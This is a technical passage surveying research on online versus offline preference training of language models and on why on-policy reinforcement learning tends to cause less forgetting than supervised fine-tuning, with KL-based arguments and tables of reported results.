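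Online training generally won more comparisons at a given KL, and its best result was higher on all four datasets. The gap was large for summarization and helpfulness and smaller for the other two. Online training did better even though it used one fixed setting, while offline training was tuned over learning rates, penalties and run lengths. The comparison matches KL but not resources, since online training also has to generate and label its samples.

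To find the cause, the team saved every pair from an online run, shuffled them and used them for offline training. The offline policy now saw the same answers with the same labels, but it improved very little, except on the chat dataset, where it nearly caught up. Light shuffling did no harm. The team also trained offline on pairs written entirely by the finished online policy. These answers were much better than the SFT model's, but the resulting policy was only slightly better than the SFT model. Pairs with at least one answer from the SFT model worked better.

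A likely reason is that comparing two answers the policy hardly ever writes teaches it little about the answers it usually writes. Suppose the policy writes general encouragement 70% of the time and two versions of a list with plans 0.5% of the time each. Training on a comparison of the two versions can make the better one ten times as likely as the other by moving probability between them, while encouragement stays at 70%. Samples from the current policy would mostly be encouragement and plain lists, so the comparisons would cover the answers users receive.

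This also fits the surprising finding by Tang and colleagues that offline policies were better than online ones at picking the better answer in a stored pair, but worse at writing answers. When Tang and colleagues used each policy's own probabilities to pick, the offline policies were right 60–70% of the time and the online policies less than half the time. All the policies also made the stored preferred answers less likely over time, the offline ones most of all.

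The importance of fresh samples depends partly on the loss. When Tang and colleagues trained policies to imitate the better answer in each pair, shuffled data from an online run worked about as well as online training. The gap between ordinary offline and online training narrowed only slowly as policies got larger. They conclude that on-policy learning is fundamentally necessary for alignment, which goes further than their results, since light shuffling did no harm and one of their two losses worked about as well without the original order.

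### When fresh samples matter most

Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) found in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* that the value of fresh samples depends on how often the reference model already writes the best answers. They based the true reward on answer length so that they could measure it exactly. In one task, the best answer was as short as possible, which the reference model rarely wrote. In another, it was of average length. They trained with PPO on 64 answers per update but generated 64 to 256 answers at a time, so the last update on each of the largest batches used answers that were three updates old.

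Fresher samples sped up progress and improved results when the ideal answer was very short, but made little difference when it was of average length. In a third task, the ideal answer was again as short as possible, but 95% of the labeled answers were artificially shortened and no longer resembled the reference model's. Fresh samples gave an even larger advantage in the reward model's score on this task. Fresher samples also gave higher rewards when a 1.4-billion-parameter model was trained with two other algorithms on AlpacaFarm, a dataset of general instructions. Those rewards came from a separate reward model that stood in for people.

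Stored pairs don't change as the policy improves. If the SFT model writes a list with plans in 1% of its answers, about 2% of stored pairs contain one. Once an online policy writes such lists in 12% of its answers, about 23% of its new pairs contain one, which gives the policy many more chances to learn what makes them good. If the best answer were already common, the stored pairs would include plenty of examples from the start.

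Tajwar and colleagues also separated the effect of fresh samples from the effect of making bad answers less likely. Offline DPO lowers the probability of bad answers, while imitating only the preferred answers does not. Offline DPO did much better than imitation when the ideal answer was rare, and about equally well when it was common. The DPO loss with fresh samples worked best on the tasks with rare ideal answers, ahead of PPO. Part of RLHF's advantage over SFT therefore comes from learning what to avoid, which a policy can also learn offline.

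### Why the reverse KL needs the policy's own samples

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, give a theoretical reason for the gap, based on how well the reference model covers the answers a policy might write. It covers a policy $\pi$ with constant $C$ if

$$\max_{x,y} \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le C.$$

Song and colleagues prove that DPO needs global coverage to guarantee a good result, while RLHF needs only local coverage if its reward model's scores are bounded. A policy is covered if no answer is more than $C$ times as likely under it as under the reference model. Global coverage requires this for every possible policy, including one that always gives the same answer, so the reference model must give every answer a probability of at least $1/C$. Local coverage requires it only for policies within a fixed KL divergence of the reference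 model.

The difference arises because the reverse KL is an average over the policy's own answers, and DPO only checks log-ratios on stored ones. For example, suppose the SFT model writes gibberish once in a billion answers, so none appears in the dataset. DPO could lower the probability of every normal answer by 10% and give the lost probability to gibberish. The log-ratio of every stored answer would fall by the same 0.105, so the DPO loss wouldn't change. The true reverse KL would be

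$$0.9 \ln 0.9 + 0.1 \ln \frac{0.1}{0.000000001} \approx 1.75 \text{ nats}.$$

An online learner would sample gibberish in one answer out of ten, and the KL penalty on each would be 18.4$\beta$.

The guarantee for RLHF is weaker than it sounds, because local coverage may be almost as hard to achieve as global coverage when the policy can move far from the reference model. If the reward model's scores lie between $-R'$ and $R'$, the trained policy stays within $2R'/\beta$ nats of the reference model. With $R' = 1$ and $\beta = 0.02$, that limit is 100 nats, farther than any policy moved in the paper's summarization tests.

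The experiments are more informative because they test fresh samples without new judgements. Song and colleagues added a reverse KL penalty to DPO and computed it on new, unlabeled answers from the policy. On TL;DR, this raised a 1.4-billion-parameter model's win rate from 42.2% to 46.4% and lowered its KL from 45 to 27 nats. For a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the win rate rose from 44.4% to 50.5% and the KL fell from 69 to 49 nats. Fresh samples can therefore help simply by showing where the policy has drifted, although Song and colleagues note that PPO still achieves higher win rates on this task.

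### Is judging easier than writing?

Online training's success is puzzling because the reward model adds no human information. It learns from the same comparisons as offline DPO, and the new samples come from the policy itself. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* proves that RLHF and DPO reach the same solution under two idealized conditions, that training finds the exact optimum and that the possible reward models correspond one-to-one with the possible policies. Song and colleagues reach a different conclusion partly because they bound the scores of RLHF's reward model but not the reward implied by a DPO policy.

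The proposed explanation is that judging an answer is often easier than writing one. For example, checking whether each career idea in a list comes with a realistic plan is easier than writing the list. If neural networks learn simple functions from fewer examples, a limited set of comparisons may be enough to train a good judge but not a good writer. RL then uses computation to find a policy that the judge rates highly. It needs to consider only policies that are optimal for some simple judge, a much smaller set than all possible policies.

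The team tested this in three ways. First, they used reward models of different sizes to pick the best of up to 25 summaries. On summaries from a 6.9-billion-parameter policy, a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model did almost as well as a 6.9-billion-parameter one, which suggests that judging needs a smaller model than writing. Next, they shortened the summaries to two words, so that writing would be about as easy as judging. Offline DPO won 21.9% of comparisons, and further online training raised this only to 23.2%. Finally, they replaced preferences with ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a human-written summary that was hidden from the models. Judging perfectly would require the information in that summary, and a policy with the same information could copy it. Online training didn't help, scoring 0.352 against 0.354 for offline DPO.

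These results fit the explanation, but they fit others too. Two-word summaries leave almost no room for mistakes to compound, so online training would also add little if its advantage came from reducing exposure bias. The ROUGE-L summaries were of normal length, so exposure bias is a less likely explanation there. But a reward model can't very accurately predict a summary's overlap with a reference summary it has never seen, and ranking new samples with a poor reward model wouldn't help under any theory.

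*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) challenges part of the argument by proving that a DPO policy can learn to recognize good answers without learning to write them. The need to learn both had been one explanation for why DPO policies judge answers less accurately than separate reward models do. A policy can separate all correct answers from incorrect ones by a margin $\delta$ while making correct answers at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$ times as likely as before. With $\delta = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, that factor is about 22,000. A model that initially wrote a correct answer once in a trillion tries could learn to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones perfectly and still write a correct one only once in 45 million tries.

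An experiment confirmed this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. Such routes are hard to find but easy to check. After training on pairs of correct and incorrect routes, a one-billion-parameter model scored routes by the probability it assigned them. It picked the correct route 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for a separate reward model, but it couldn't generate any correct routes.

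Their own explanation is that a DPO policy relies too much on exact wording. Training it to favour one career plan may not raise the probability of a paraphrase, and can even lower it. A separate reward model bases its score on the network's internal representation of the whole answer, which is often similar for paraphrases. In their tests, separate reward models were more robust when the team paraphrased or translated answers, but not when the subject changed to mathematics or code. This still gives online training an advantage, whether or not judging is easier than writing, because the reward model can apply what it learned from old answers to differently worded new ones.

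How much easier it is to judge an answer than to generate one also varies between tasks. *The Future of Facts* (2026) trained models on invented facts and found that they could verify facts better than they could generate them, but only within a certain range of exposure to the data. It cites earlier tests in which a Qwen model showed no such advantage on factual questions.

### Generalization and variety

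Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, tested whether RLHF's advantage over SFT extends to unfamiliar inputs. They compared SFT, PPO with a KL coefficient of 0.05, and best-of-16 sampling from the SFT model, all based on a 7B LLaMA model. They also tested models trained to summarize Reddit posts on news articles, and models trained on ordinary instructions on a broader set and on a harder set in which each instruction had several steps. GPT-4 compared the outputs with reference answers.

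RLHF beat SFT on every test, whether the inputs were familiar or new. It is less clear whether RLHF generalized better, because a model that starts ahead can stay ahead even if its performance drops just as much on new inputs. On news articles and the broader instructions, performance dropped by about the same amount for all the methods. RLHF's performance dropped clearly less than SFT's only on the multi-step instructions. In direct comparisons, RLHF's win rate against SFT also rose by about 3.5 points from familiar instructions to the broader set.

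Best-of-16 beat RLHF on both summarization tests, although RLHF won on instruction following. Since best-of-16 doesn't train the policy, a good reward model can produce much of the gain without teaching the policy to handle its own mistakes. However, best-of-16 takes a lot of compute to deploy because it has to generate 16 answers for every request.

RLHF's summaries were also less varied. The team sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts and measured variety in wording, meaning and logical content. RLHF greatly reduced variety in wording and meaning among summaries of the same post, and slightly reduced it between summaries of different posts. Variety in logical content didn't change. Early tests on instruction following showed no meaningful differences, possibly because the measures work poorly on long answers.

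Raising the KL coefficient lowered quality and reduced variety further. At the theoretical optimum, a large enough penalty would return the policy to the SFT model and restore the lost variety, so either the tested coefficients were too low or training ended far from the optimum.

### Mixed results for the model's own answers

A model's own answers aren't always the best training data. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-Based LM*, trained three models with DPO for two rounds, using either stored answers from a public dataset or the model's own answers. The same preference model labeled both kinds. Their measure was the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general instructions, adjusted for answer length:

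| Training data | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr (7B) | Phi-2 (2.7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| Stored answers | 27.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% |
| Own answers | 34.0% | 13.7% | 4.2% |
| Stored, then stored | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% |
| Stored, then own | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% |

In the first round, Llama gained three times as much from training on its own answers as from training on stored ones. Zephyr gained more from stored answers at first, then much more from its own. Phi-2 got slightly worse when it trained on its own answers. Sun and colleagues propose that training has two stages, and that a model needs varied answers in the first to learn what people prefer and high-quality answers in the second.

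At least part of the pattern has a simpler explanation. The stored answers came from a range of models, including GPT-4, so a weak model could learn from better answers than it could write itself. Llama had already been trained extensively and had less to learn from them. The experiment therefore compares different sources of answers as well as fresh and old samples.

### Refreshing samples only periodically

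Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, tested how often a developer needs to refresh the samples. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO, updating the answer-generating model every step, every 5, 10 or 100 steps, or never. In the offline version, the starting model wrote all the answers, which is close to what *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* calls online DPO. So *All Roads* measures the gain from having a reward model rank new answers from the starting policy, and *Bridging* measures the further gain from replacing those answers as the policy changes.

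| Training | Mathematics (Math500) | Chat (AlpacaEval 2.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4% | 27.3% |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 53.2% |
| DPO, refreshed every 100 steps | 58.9% | – |
| DPO, refreshed every 10 steps | 57.2% | 81.6% |
| DPO, refreshed every 5 steps | – | 78.7% |
| DPO, refreshed every step | 58.7% | 83.1% |
| GRPO, refreshed every step | 58.1% | 75.2% |

Offline DPO improved about half as much as fully online DPO on both tasks. Periodic refreshing recovered nearly all of the remaining gain, and on mathematics, refreshing every 100 steps worked as well as refreshing every step. Similarly, Tang and colleagues found light shuffling harmless, and a one-step delay did only a little harm in Noukhovitch and colleagues' RLHF experiments.

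The chat results are less certain. GPT-4 judged them, a reward model provided the training signal and helped choose which checkpoint to test, and the longest refresh interval was only 10 steps. Because the reward for chat is learned, the best interval may also differ from the one for mathematics.

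## Why training on its own samples keeps a model close to its start

On-policy RL often leaves a model close to where it started, even without a KL penalty. It learns only from answers the model already gives, so it mostly changes how often those answers appear, whereas supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can teach answers the model would almost never have written. This may explain why RL tends to do less damage than SFT to a model's other abilities.

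### The smallest change that makes a model always right

Suppose a model $p$ solves a problem with probability $p(S)$, where $S$ is the set of correct answers. Sampling answers and keeping only the correct ones, known as rejection sampling, produces the filtered model $p(y \mid S) = p(y)/p(S)$. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, prove that of all the policies that are always right, this one has the smallest reverse KL from the original model. An always-correct policy $q$ puts all its probability on $S$, where $p(y) = p(S)\,p(y \mid S)$, so

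$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_{y \in S} q(y) \log \frac{q(y)}{p(S)\,p(y \mid S)} = \mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid S)\big) - \log p(S).$$

The last term is the same for every $q$, and the term before it is zero only for the filtered model.

If the model is right 20% of the time, the smallest change needed to make it always right is $-\ln 0.2 \approx 1.6$ nats. If it instead learns to always give one correct answer that had a probability of 0.001, the change is $-\ln 0.001 \approx 6.9$ nats. The extra 5.3 nats come from abandoning the other correct answers.

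With a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for incorrect ones, a policy gradient raises the log-probability of the correct samples, which moves the policy towards a version of itself filtered to give only correct answers. Shenfeld and colleagues treat RL as a repeated cycle of filtering the policy's answers and fitting the policy to those that remain. They prove that this cycle converges to the always-correct policy closest to the starting model, among those the model can represent. The proof requires the possible policies to form a convex family (in the detailed version, an exponential family), and they acknowledge that the policies a neural network can represent generally don't.

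It also requires each fit to be nearly complete, whereas ordinary RL takes a small step and then samples again. If a model solves a problem by algebra in 20% of attempts, by geometry in 9% and by trial and error in 1%, the filtered model uses algebra 67% of the time. But if RL takes small steps and each answer has its own parameter, algebra makes up 94% of the correct answers by the time accuracy reaches 99%, because common answers get larger updates. The reverse KL is then 1.36 nats, compared with a minimum of 1.14 for that accuracy. RL therefore ends up fairly near the closest solution without reaching it, while a model that learned to use only trial and error would move 4.6 nats.

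The argument assumes a reward that treats all correct answers alike, so it is much weaker for RLHF. Once a policy always answers correctly, such a reward no longer pushes it to change. A reward model scores almost every answer differently, so without a penalty the policy can keep increasing its reward until it writes only the highest-scoring answer. Gao and colleagues' RL runs, most of which had no penalty, moved much farther from the starting model than best-of-$n$ sampling did for the same improvement.

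### RL's Razor

To test whether RL causes less forgetting in practice, Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use. They used GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward and no KL penalty, and compared it with SFT on the same prompts. DeepSeek R1 wrote the SFT answers for mathematics, and GPT-4o wrote the chemistry answers. They measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks, which covered abilities such as general knowledge and programming.

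The team trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved. With RL, scores on the old benchmarks barely changed as the model learned the new task. SFT reached similar scores on the new task only by forgetting much more, especially in mathematics.

To find out what predicts forgetting, they built a toy task that they could train to completion hundreds of times. A small network learned to label handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then trained further on the digits alone. A digit label counted as correct if it had the right parity, so any even digit was a correct label for a picture of a 4. One SFT dataset labeled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. A network that already spread its answers equally over the five even digits would have to move 1.6 nats to match these labels, without becoming more accurate.

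Forgetting on the clothing pictures followed a single curve when plotted against the forward KL from the starting network, measured on the digits. A quadratic fit accounted for 96% of the variation across RL and SFT runs ($R^2 = 0.96$). Changes in the network's weights predicted forgetting much less well, with an $R^2$ of at most 0.58. For the language models, the fit with KL had an $R^2$ of 0.71.

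On the chemistry task, Shenfeld and colleagues separated the effect of using the policy's own samples from that of learning from bad answers:

| Method | Source of answers | Learns from incorrect answers | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | current policy | yes | low |
| 1–0 REINFORCE | current policy | no | low |
| SimPO | fixed dataset | yes | high |
| SFT | fixed dataset | no | high |

1–0 REINFORCE only imitates the policy's own correct answers, and SimPO is an offline method related to DPO. The two on-policy methods also had a smaller KL divergence from the starting model at the same accuracy. The difference on this task therefore came from the source of the answers rather than from learning from mistakes.

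SFT can also provide this benefit. In the toy task, the team could calculate which correct labels required the smallest change from the starting network. SFT on these labels caused less forgetting than RL did, and SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained network matched RL's trade-off. The final distribution therefore seems to matter more than the algorithm that produced it. RL's advantage is that it finds a nearby distribution without anyone having to calculate it.

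### Gaps in the argument

The theorem is about reverse KL, while the best predictor of forgetting was forward KL, though reverse KL did nearly as well in the toy task, with an $R^2$ of 0.93. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) also shows that the same policy minimizes both measures at any given success rate below 100%. That policy keeps the starting model's proportions among correct answers and among incorrect ones. Raising accuracy from 20% to 90% in this way gives a forward KL of 1.4 nats. If one answer that started at probability 0.001 makes up 99.9% of the correct answers instead, the forward KL is 2.7 nats. At exactly 100% accuracy, the forward KL is infinite for every policy, because the starting model gave wrong answers some probability.

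Shenfeld and colleagues didn't study online off-policy methods, so their results don't show how stale rollouts affect forgetting. Some of their runs made two passes over each batch, but this departs from on-policy training much less than the delays in asynchronous systems do. They also don't explain why a larger KL on the new task should harm old abilities.

Another weakness of the four-way comparison is that its fixed datasets came from other models. It therefore doesn't show whether offline methods cause more forgetting because their data are old or because another model wrote them.

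### Retaining by Doing

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, separated these two explanations. They trained Llama and Qwen models with one to eight billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic puzzles, and measured the average loss on the other tasks, which included mathematics and safety tests. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote the answers for ordinary SFT. For Llama 3.1 8B, the changes in percentage points were:

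| New task | SFT: gain / loss elsewhere | REINFORCE: gain / loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain / loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 25.2 / 27.8 | 17.8 / 7.7 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| Knowledge | 11.1 / 38.5 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Puzzles | 25.5 / 36.4 | 7.5 / −0.8 | 60.4 / −0.5 |

Chatbot quality followed the same pattern. On AlpacaEval, this model's win rate was 41.6% before training. After training on the puzzles, it was 42.0% with RL and zero with SFT.

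The main GRPO runs used a KL coefficient of 0.05, but removing the penalty made little difference, except for Llama models trained on instruction following. This is direct evidence that the explicit penalty isn't the main reason RL causes less forgetting.

In a variant called Self-SFT, the starting model wrote five answers to each prompt and then trained on the correct ones. After training on general knowledge, a Llama model with one billion parameters lost 34.6 points on other tasks with Self-SFT and only 0.3 with GRPO. Its forward KL from the starting model was 39.3 after Self-SFT and 4.1 after GRPO. Yet the lemma suggests that Self-SFT should change the model as little as possible, because the correct answers are samples from the filtered model.

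Training a model toward a target close to its start therefore doesn't guarantee that it stays close. One likely reason is that a few stored answers per prompt represent the whole filtered distribution poorly, and repeated training on them teaches the model their exact wording. Lowering the learning rate reduced forgetting, but the model also learned less of the new task, even with more training.

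Iterative-SFT, in which the model generates new answers at the start of each pass through the data, matched or beat ordinary SFT on the new task with little or no forgetting. SFT on answers saved from an RL run also caused much less forgetting than ordinary SFT. As with online DPO, samples that are somewhat out of date can still provide most of the benefit.

Chen and colleagues found a weaker link between KL and forgetting than Shenfeld and colleagues did. The correlation was 0.52, so a straight-line fit has an $R^2$ of only 0.27. In the results they list for two small models, GRPO always had the smallest KL and the least forgetting. But in four of the six comparisons between SFT and Self-SFT, the model with the larger KL forgot less.

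Part of the disagreement may come from combining different tasks. For the small Qwen model, GRPO on puzzles had a KL of 34.9 and lost 0.9 points elsewhere, while Self-SFT on general knowledge had a KL of 3.0 and lost 14.0 points. KL seems to be a better guide to these losses when comparing methods on one task than when comparing tasks.

### Models with several modes

Chen and colleagues offer another explanation, based on the KL between the policy and an ideal target policy rather than the starting model. SFT minimizes the forward KL from the target, which heavily penalizes a policy for missing anything the target does. RL with a KL penalty minimizes the reverse KL, which tolerates such gaps. One might therefore expect RL to forget more, because it could learn the new task and lose everything else.

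They tested this in a simulation where the target was a curve with two peaks (modes), a large one for old knowledge and a small one for the new task. First they gave the policy a single peak, which had to move away from the old peak to reach the new one. By the time the policy had learned the new task, its overlap with the old peak had fallen by 0.64 with forward KL and by 0.70 with reverse KL, which corresponds to RL, so RL caused slightly more forgetting.

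The result reversed when the policy had two peaks of its own. With reverse KL, one peak stayed on the old knowledge while the other moved to the new task. Forward KL moved probability out of the old peak to cover the new one, and the overlap fell by 0.12. Chen and colleagues argue that language models are more like the policy with two peaks, because they already have many distinct kinds of behaviour.

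The simulation favours RL in one respect, since the forward-KL policy was trained only on samples from the new peak, and its data did nothing to preserve the old one. Real SFT has the same problem when its dataset covers only the new task, but developers can mix in older data. In the simulation, RL also began to forget when the new task was farther from anything the policy already did. A language model's old abilities mostly concern different prompts from those in the new task, whereas the simulation has no prompts.

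### Later tests of forgetting

Other evidence on KL as a predictor of forgetting is mixed. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that after fine-tuning on grade-school mathematics, models' safety and helpfulness scores fell as KL from the starting model grew, though less in larger models. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate positive correlation between KL and forgetting on one dataset and often a negative one on another, but it had only six data points for each model and task.

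*Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) used a different measure of distance, maximum mean discrepancy. An aggressive SFT run and an on-policy distillation run moved almost equally far (0.01093 and 0.01092), but the SFT run retained 83% of earlier performance and the distillation run 95%. The experiment was small, but it suggests that models can move the same distance and still change in importantly different ways.

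RL's advantage also shrinks when a model learns several tasks in a row. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, trained a four-billion-parameter vision-language model on five tasks, including medical questions, navigation and financial charts. They measured accuracy on each task immediately after training on it and again at the end:

| Method | Average just after training | Average at the end |
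|---|---|---|
| SFT | 62.8% | 40.3% |
| GRPO without a KL penalty | 59.3% | 48.5% |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 58.7% | 52.2% |

RL lost about half as much as SFT, but its 11-point loss is still substantial. The penalty helped this model, though it didn't consistently improve final accuracy across the three model sizes tested. Luo and colleagues blame the fact that training measures the KL only on the current task's prompts, which gives little information about earlier tasks unless they are similar. The same weakness may explain InstructGPT's losses.

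On-policy training can cause forgetting even when the task stays the same. In *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) saved the successful answers from GRPO runs without a KL penalty, then used those answers for SFT, either in their original order or shuffled. For a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, average accuracy ended 7.9 points below the best level reached on each problem with the original order, and 3.6 points below with the shuffled order. The model trained in the original order also solved fewer problems within 64 attempts (51.9% against 59.4%).

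The answers were identical, so the order must have caused the difference. As a policy changes, it stops producing some of its earlier solutions and so is no longer trained on them. Problems it always solves also drop out of training, because their rewards are all equal. Shen and colleagues reduced forgetting by mixing old successes back into RL training. Samples from the current policy keep each update local, but some older samples can help the policy retain what it learned earlier.

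### Does RL generalize while SFT memorizes?

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) provide the best-known evidence that RL also handles unfamiliar inputs better. They trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model to navigate city streets in a task called V-IRL. During training, the model gave directions such as "north" and "east". The test required "left" and "right" instead, and the prompt explained the change.

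In the text-only version, the starting model chose the right step 80.8% of the time under the new rule. RL raised this to 91.8%, while SFT with the same amount of computation lowered it to 1.3%. The differences were smaller in an arithmetic card game when the values of the face cards were changed. RL raised success from 11.5% to 15.0%, and SFT lowered it to 3.4%.

Both methods began from the same SFT checkpoint, so the experiment compares RL after SFT with more SFT. The starting model could already follow the new navigation rule, so SFT's collapse was mainly forgetting. RL failed on the card game without any SFT, because the base model didn't follow instructions well enough to earn rewards. RL also couldn't fix a checkpoint that had received too much SFT.

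The RL setup also had the advantage of letting the model revise its answer using feedback from a checker. In the card game, RL improved accuracy under the new rule by 6.0 points with up to ten attempts, but by only 0.5 points with one. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) reports that RL can recover abilities lost during SFT, but generally does no better on unfamiliar inputs than the best earlier SFT checkpoint.

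In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) reproduced SFT's collapse on the card game and Sokoban, and traced it to the training prompts. The instructions never changed during training, so the model learned to ignore them. When the prompt renamed the Sokoban moves but the scoring still used the old names, the SFT model did almost as well as on the original task.

Changing the names of the moves between training examples fixed most of this. A Qwen model's success rate with three unfamiliar sets of names rose from zero to between 84% and 92%. Adding worked reasoning to the examples raised it to between 97% and 100%, while RL reached 55% to 76%. However, the worked reasoning came from a model that the team had trained with RL on the same task.

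Lin and colleagues also added a KL penalty to ordinary SFT. With the strongest penalty, a Llama model's success rate with one unfamiliar set of Sokoban commands rose from zero to 77%, but its success rate on the original task fell from 92% to 78%. In the card game, the same penalty cut success under the original rule from 71% to 10% and barely helped with new rules. Forcing a model to stay close to its start therefore doesn't ensure that it finds a nearby solution that works.

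The newest challenge comes from Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who note in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* that earlier comparisons often gave SFT one correct answer per problem while RL learned from many. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on twelve other kinds of reasoning. RL raised the average score from 33.8 to 43.8, and SFT with one answer per problem did worse. SFT with about 138,000 answers, as many as RL had used, did about as well as RL, even though about 98,000 of those answers were wrong.

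SFT on a mixture of 90% answers from an RL-trained copy of the model and 10% from a larger model did better than RL. In the smaller datasets, too, answers from the RL-trained copy led to better general reasoning than answers from the larger model. This fits the idea that training a model on answers close to its own does less damage. But a developer who uses this mixture still has to run RL first to produce most of the SFT data.
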